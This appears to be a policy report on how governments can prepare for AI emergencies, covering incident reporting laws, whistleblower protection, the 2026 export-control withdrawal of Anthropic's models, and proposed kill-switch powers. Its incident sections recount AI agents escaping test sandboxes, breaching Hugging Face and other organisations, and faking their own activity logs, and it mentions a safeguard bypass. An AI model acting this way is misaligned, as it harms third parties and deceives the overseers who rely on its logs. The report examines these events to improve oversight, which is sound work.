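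An allied institute may be the quickest source of help because it already has a team. Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, and those that use Inspect can exchange tests fairly easily. Since 2024, the UK and US have had an agreement to test models jointly, share research and transfer staff. A foreign institute may be freer than a domestic one to criticise a powerful local company. But a country that relies on a foreign institute gives up control over what gets tested and when, and September's dispute showed that the ally's access may depend on a third party.

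AI systems already do some of the testing work, such as marking answers, attacking safeguards, summarising transcripts and writing code for new tests. This could greatly reduce the number of people a team needs, and it avoids some of the training delays that Brooks described. The team still needs access agreements and secure facilities. Experts also have to check a sample of the AI's judgements, because an automated marker can make the same mistake thousands of times.

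Relying on automated testers can also reduce a government's independence, though less obviously than borrowing staff does. The companies whose models need testing make the most capable automated testers. Governments can use one company's model to examine another's, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, but a weaker tester may miss concealed behavior in a stronger model. Governments also need to know that the tester will be available. A British team that depended on Mythos to run its tests could have lost it overnight in June 2026, when the US banned access worldwide.

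## Channels for reporting and sharing news of incidents

A testing team can investigate a dangerous model only after someone reports the danger. An incident channel is an agreed path from the person who sees a problem to someone who can act on it. Companies can send mandatory reports to a regulator or share news confidentially with one another. Employees can go to the authorities themselves if the law protects them from retaliation. Governments can contact each other directly.

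Incident channels affect the lead-time test for every other capacity, because warning time starts only when decision-makers accept a warning. If news of an incident stays inside a company for eight weeks, officials lose eight weeks in which they could have patched software or activated a reserve. A government has to build the channel before a warning comes, because the channel is supposed to deliver that warning.

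### How the news travelled in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around the end of May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. Hugging Face then found intruders on its servers and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

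The public learned of the breach more than seven weeks after the first sign, and the victim announced it before OpenAI did. Reporting inside OpenAI failed first, since the people who saw the early signs did not get the test stopped. A reporting law would have helped only if it had made someone at OpenAI treat those signs as reportable.

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The incidents had gone undetected for up to three months, but once Anthropic looked,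 it found and disclosed them within a week, partly because it had kept the transcripts.

UK AISI found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). UK AISI is part of the government, so this news did not depend on a company's willingness to share it. Other news came out through journalists. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, relays a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

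Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents are missing from this list. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a developer's silence does not mean it has had no incidents.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers to report incidents, but New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

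| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | The same as in California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
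| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Reports known | No public count | None, as the law is not yet in force | No public count |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of California's law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, the report can do little to prevent the damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee covers the late amendments that narrowed some categories by requiring harm.

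The remaining kind of incident, which does not require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED attributes this partly to the law's express exclusion of the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. On their reading, it arguably did not apply because OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.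 They thought it unclear whether the agents had been deceptive, and found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to establish.

Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August, an outside review found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A company would still have to decide whether there was a catastrophic risk before it knew whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only in the investigation a report is supposed to start.

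Even a mandatory report might have given California little information, because it has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The committee's chair said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The first official summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

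OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting, by 16 November. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January. To change the rules within six to 12 months, the state would need to pass an urgent bill by a two-thirds vote or use another route, such as the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

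New York copied California's definition of an incident and shortened the reporting deadline. Its new office can also write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The office could use them to clarify some of the terms that caused trouble in California. Illinois used the same definition in its law, SB 315, so all three states have the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

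The European rules are broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes stolen weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

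It is unclear whether these rules cover tests on unreleased models. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These enquiries began after the companies had publicly disclosed the incidents, so they do not show that the reporting channel worked.

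### Sharing among companies

A report to a regulator may not reach other companies with the same problem. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its July review. Confidential sharing through the Forum may have provided other useful news, but public disclosure seems to have mattered more in this case.

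Other industries use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect reports of attacks from their members and circulate warnings without naming the victim. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to cover AI threats and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI and the national cyber director. More than 16 months later, there is no public sign that the centre has opened. American banks opened theirs in October 1999, about 17 months after a presidential directive encouraged industries to create such centres.

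CISA, the US cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, probably has the most relevant experience of any agency. But it was not on the White House's AI task force when *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' worries that the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres. That would give the industry access to a range of existing federal services, which should be quicker than creating new ones.

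Companies also need legal protection to share information about incidents with each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share details of cyber threats. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and was again close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force was then discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. If the law expires, companies' lawyers may tell them to stop sharing just when officials want more reports. The law was also written for ordinary hacking, so a company might doubt that it covers news of a model deceiving its testers.

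### Employees who report on their own

Employees can tell the authorities about a danger that their company has missed or prefers not to disclose. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the company's response.

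The protection has gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators, and that catastrophic risk again means at least dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. An engineer who sees an agent reach the internet may not know whether the danger is that large. LawAI also finds it unclear what will happen after someone files a report.

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for confidential reports in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool, but EU law may not protect them from an American employer.

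Fear of losing money can keep people quiet even where the law protects them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. A new law can cancel such agreements at once, but employees may wait to see how a few colleagues fare before they rely on it.

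### What aviation needed

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

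The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme within about five months of the crash. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which had no power over pilots, would collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, 16 months after the crash.

NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it.

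NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. The total has since passed two million. Some of this growth came from online forms and from airlines that forward reports from their own programmes, so trust grew less than the number of reports. But the system could hardly have lasted fifty years if pilots had thought NASA would expose them.

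AI regulators would find parts of this hard to copy. AI engineers are not licensed, so a regulator cannot reward them for reporting by promising not to suspend their licences. The source of a report is also much harder to hide when there are only a handful of leading developers. Anyone in the field could probably guess which company a report about a new model's hacking abilities came from.

### A phone number and a working channel

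An official could set up a phone number for AI incidents in a day, but the people making and receiving reports would still need to agree on what counts as an incident. In this year's figures, UK AISI counted unauthorised action on the internet in 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates are not comparable because the tests were different, but a regulator that received them without definitions might think they were.

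People who call to report an incident need legal protection before they call, and legislation takes time. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026, more than nine months before it takes effect. California's law took effect just three months after the governor signed it.

Someone then has to judge how much each reported incident matters. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with fires and earthquakes, but deciding whether an agent's escape was a fluke or a serious warning takes the same scarce skills as evaluating models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the office, which is a first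 step toward building those skills there.

Trust probably takes the longest to build. A company learns whether officials keep secrets and respond sensibly only by sending them a few reports, preferably about small problems. If the channel opens during a crisis, a company's first report may be the most damaging one it has ever had to make. A government could write emergency rules in weeks, but judging by the aviation and banking examples, creating a new body that people will use may take 16 or 17 months. That is much longer than the five to nine months' notice estimated earlier for some hacking abilities.

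### Lines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders relied on messages that could take hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line, which was working by the end of August. It used written text to reduce misunderstandings, and operators on both sides tested it every hour. Even after a near catastrophe, the two sides took eight months to agree on the line, longer than the ten weeks it took to build.

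Governments can sometimes use an existing communication channel for a new subject. The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988, with staff on duty around the clock. In 2013, the US and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the US election.

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. They agreed on another for cybercrime in 2015. None was designed for AI, and a call may go unanswered. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that when Washington used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese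 balloon.

The RAND players who wanted a private line to Beijing would have needed Chinese officials authorised to answer it, and some way to be believed. A government that says a rogue AI launched an attack from its territory might be telling the truth or hiding an attack of its own. Technical staff on both sides could prepare by agreeing what evidence to send, such as logs or the addresses of affected machines, and by practising with minor incidents. They would be less likely to share news of stolen model weights, since each side may suspect the other of the theft.

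### Too many reports, and reports used as evidence

A broad reporting rule can bring officials many reports they don't need. After European privacy law began requiring companies to report serious data breaches within 72 hours, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line in the summer of 2018. It said about a third of them concerned breaches that did not need reporting. Companies reported too much because they thought it was safer than risking a large fine.

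Officials seem less likely to be flooded with reports from AI developers, because there are so few developers. The public could send far more, since over a billion people use AI. SB 53 deals with this by requiring officials to review developers' reports but making review of the public's reports optional. That saves time, but a victim such as Hugging Face may be the first to notice an incident. Somebody should therefore at least skim the public reports for likely incidents.

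Legal risk is a more serious objection. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A company that had kept quiet about a similar incident would have avoided all this, at least for a time. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Requiring all companies to report reduces this disadvantage, provided that officials sometimes catch those that don't.

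Governments could also promise not to use the report itself as evidence, but still investigate the incident by other means. The promise should have limits like those in aviation, or a company could escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it promptly. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and would accept a brief notice during an emergency with a full account later. The brief notice would let engineers deal with the problem first.

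Confidentiality can also keep outside researchers from studying an incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and even the versions that reach legislators may have trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) reported. Outside researchers did much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face hack, which was possible only because both companies had published details. A regulator could keep the first notice private and publish a fuller account once the companies had fixed the vulnerabilities.

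A brief notice also works better if it is triggered by something staff can observe. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge on 27 June whether the activity was serious, and they underestimated it. If they had been required to report any unauthorised internet access by an agent within a day, they would not have needed to judge its seriousness, and the state could have heard about the agents more than three weeks before the public did. Such a rule would also produce many reports of harmless mistakes, so officials would need enough trained staff to read them.

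## Legal powers and practised decisions

An official who understands an incident report still needs permission to act on it. That requires a legal power, a trigger for using it, a named person who decides, and a procedure that the people involved have practised. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026, three days after their release, it had a legal power of sorts but little of the other three.

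A president can name a decision-maker and use an existing statute the same day, but only legislators can create a power that no statute contains. A trigger is easy to write down, but it is useful only if tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Nobody can create a practised procedure by order, because it requires people who have done the job before.

| Element | What it takes to create | What the US had on 12 June 2026 |
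|---|---|---|
| Power | A statute, or a new use of an old one | An export control law from 2018 |
| Trigger | Tests, and agreement on which results matter | Nothing public; a classified hacking test was due by 1 August |
| Decision-maker | An order | The National Security Agency's director for classifying models, nobody for withdrawing them |
| Practised procedure | Rehearsals with the companies | None on public record |

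### A task force and a voluntary order

Within days of Mythos Preview's arrival in April, the White House formed a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. IFP points out that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, still lacked access to the model weeks later, although dozens of companies had it. There was no obvious legal obstacle, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had decided in advance which agencies would need a new model first.

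In May the administration invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch the president sign an executive order on AI, then cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly caused the cancellation. President Trump signed a version of the order 12 days later, on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical, but the final one cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

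The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop the classified hacking test and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also addressed the gap exposed in April by telling CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to such models where appropriate. It disclaimed any mandatory licensing and had no procedure for withdrawing a model already on sale.

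### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a Reuters story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The think tank CEPA says Britain had also reviewed it.

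Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his concerns to the White House. After officials told Anthropic that export controls were coming, chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

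The letter arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

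Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute.

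Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

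Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for these and future models and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

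### Who took the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

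CAISI had little influence on the decision, despite apparently having tested the model. Transformer reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do, but that the outcome depended on a contest for influence. Those competing included Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick appears to have mattered less, and Bessent and Wiles later pressed Lutnick's department to reopen access. Kessler and Transformer could both be right if CAISI supplied an assessment and the decision-makers gave it little weight.

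Leaving out the other departments probably saved time, but it gave the State Department no formal chance to point out which allies were relying on the models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department often uses "is informed" letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

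*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation governs exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in listed countries. Neither obviously covers a Canadian accountant who types a question into Fable.

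Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sees its answers but never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train an imitation on those answers, but the rules exempt compiled programs from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them.

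Mayer Brown points out that the bureau had said in earlier opinions on cloud computing that remote use was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Other statutes are no better suited to regulating remote access. Sanctions law, for example, covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

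Some lawyers were less doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He also suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make something on the control list. That theory avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the user receives the answer, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

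A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The uncertainty would matter more in a worse crisis. Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing against it, but a company that expected to win might ask a judge to suspend the order, and the government could spend days defending a power it needed immediately.

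### What the order achieved and what it cost

The letter was a fast emergency measure that got a model officials considered dangerous off the market within three days of its release. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though sternly critical, accepts that another administration might have done something similar. Officials could not be sure on that Friday how far the bypass went, and losing Fable for 19 days would have been a small harm compared with a serious attack that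 the order prevented.

The gain in safety is hard to measure, though, and the new filter also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to see why the old ones were grounds for an emergency. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks or longer.

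Better preparation could have reduced several of the harms. Americans lost access because the company could not separate them from foreigners, and the officials who wrote the letter either did not know this or accepted it. One rehearsal would have revealed the problem. The response looked disproportionate because there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Bailey (2026) writes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the government could not tell a new danger from "an old vulnerability in a more powerful wrapper". The legal dispute arose because Congress had never passed a statute for the purpose.

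The harm to allies came partly from a lack of preparation and partly from a political decision. The European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, and it lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A list of trusted foreign defenders, drawn up beforehand, could have gone out with the letter. But when Lutnick made exceptions two weeks later, he chose to exempt only American organisations. A week before the letter, the administration had issued a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then made Anthropic do this to America's allies.

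Any order from the administration to Anthropic would have had a political drawback, because some people would have seen it as retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court. Officials could have reduced suspicion of their motives by publishing their reasons, which required no new capacity.

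### A secret framework and several bills

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

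Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of American politics, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. That day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and waited until 8 July for approval to launch the model widely. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

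A secret trigger can still work if the right people know it. OpenAI and Anthropic have presumably seen the parts that apply to them. But a new developer, a cloud provider or a hospital that relies on a model cannot prepare for a rule it has never read. Officials who join the government during a crisis may not know the rule either.

California's review of SB 53 was due to produce recommendations in November, and a bill in Congress would create an explicit emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). However, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had begun work before the attack became public. Developers with at least $500 million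 in annual revenue would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and could fine them up to $20 million a day for refusing. FindLaw adds that the Director of National Intelligence and the commerce secretary would share in the decision.

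This bill would create a power, name the people who use it and make companies prepare. Its weakness is the revenue threshold, since a small company running a stolen or downloaded model could be just as dangerous. Three officials may also take longer to agree than one, unless they have practised. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

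In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises. It wanted ministers to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to models, according to TIME. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since proposed UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It covers all four elements:

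- **Power:** the government could order a data centre, or an AI system that it runs, to shut down.
- **Trigger:** the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise important networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk.
- **Decision-maker:** the Secretary of State decides and must explain the decision to Parliament within seven days.
- **Procedure:** data centre operators must install the necessary equipment, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises.

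The High Court could cancel some enforcement measures or order compensation. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June, but Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. Even if Parliament passes them, a British minister could not switch off a data centre in Virginia. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

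*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying such measures to test results. Chinese regulators would require each leading developer to name dangerous abilities, test for them at set intervals, and commit in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. China's 2025 guide for generative AI has four levels of severity, and its emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. The proposal mainly covers the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. It therefore gives less help to someone who must decide what to do once an emergency has begun.

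### What a company needs before it can obey

A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, points out that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw a public service within hours. That case was fairly easy because the company controlled the service, knew where the models were running and wanted to comply.

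A developer first needs an accurate record of every place its model runs. Fable was available through Anthropic's own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had to restore access on those three clouds separately. Employees may be running other copies for research, and a government worried about what a model does inside the company would want to stop those too. Training is easier to interrupt, since developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved copy.

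Partial shutdowns need more preparation than complete ones. A company might want to block one country, one type of request or one group of customers while leaving the model on for people who defend power grids. Anthropic already sends requests that Fable's filter blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a similar arrangement could make a wider shutdown less disruptive. Blocking foreigners would take much longer to prepare, because someone would have to check the identities of what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of users, many of whom would object.

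Switching off a model may not stop everything it has started. An agent can launch ordinary programs, create passwords or copy files to other computers, and these remain when the model stops answering. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have halted its agents, but somebody still had to clean the servers they had entered. The company must also keep its logs, or the shutdown could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days helps preserve such evidence, but gives those customers somewhat less privacy.

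The order has to reach a person who can carry it out. That person needs to know it is genuine, since a forged shutdown order would be an easy way to attack a rival or a country. Afterwards, both sides need to know what the company must do before it can restart. Sobel's amendment covers this by requiring an incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence.

None of this works on a model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at other points. A government could order cloud companies within its borders to stop hosting the model, but it could not give that order to everyone who has downloaded it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that American officials may also struggle to block publication in the first place,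 because a series of Supreme Court rulings has left them only a narrow legal path.

### Rehearsing the decision

Participants in publicly documented AI exercises have mostly practised discussing what to do. In RAND's game, for example, players debated how to respond to the rogue agents in Los Angeles, but nobody had to shut down a real system.

CISA came closer to practising a real response in June 2024, when it ran its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack. A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September. The main product was a playbook, published in January 2025, on what information companies should volunteer and how CISA would pass it on. It did not cover ordering a company to stop. The exercises also did not secure CISA early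 access to Mythos Preview, which appeared 15 months after the playbook.

Britain's War Book of 1939, an older example of a plan meant for immediate use, set out what each department would do when war began. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or used it without existing emergency powers and a continuous series of War Books going back to 1911. He also draws on the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who helped prepare the Book, which describe problems with assuming that officials who had never seen it could simply activate it. A secret AI framework risks the same problems, because the officials who have to activate it may never have seen it.

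An exercise for the events of June could have been simple. An official could have sent a developer a mock letter barring foreign nationals and asked for a reply within two hours. The company would have answered that it could not tell who was foreign, and both sides could then have spent some months working on a narrower tool. Planning such a drill might take weeks, so a government could run one after a fairly short warning, but it would have less chance of fixing the problems the drill revealed. Staff also change jobs, so a drill held three years ago may have trained nobody who is now on duty.

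Rehearsals can also mislead, as Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise did about ventilators. A drill will probably make a shutdown look easier than it is if the company knows the date, every engineer is available and the model does not resist.

### Triggers that describe the wrong crisis

Officials who set a legal trigger in advance can only describe the crises they have imagined. California's reporting law missed the Hugging Face attack for this reason. Trump's June order identifies powerful models by their hacking ability, so it could miss a model that hacks poorly but can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Sobel's amendment applies only when a network has been compromised, so it could miss the same model. The Kill Switch Act, as Tom's Hardware describes it, applies to deployed models, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

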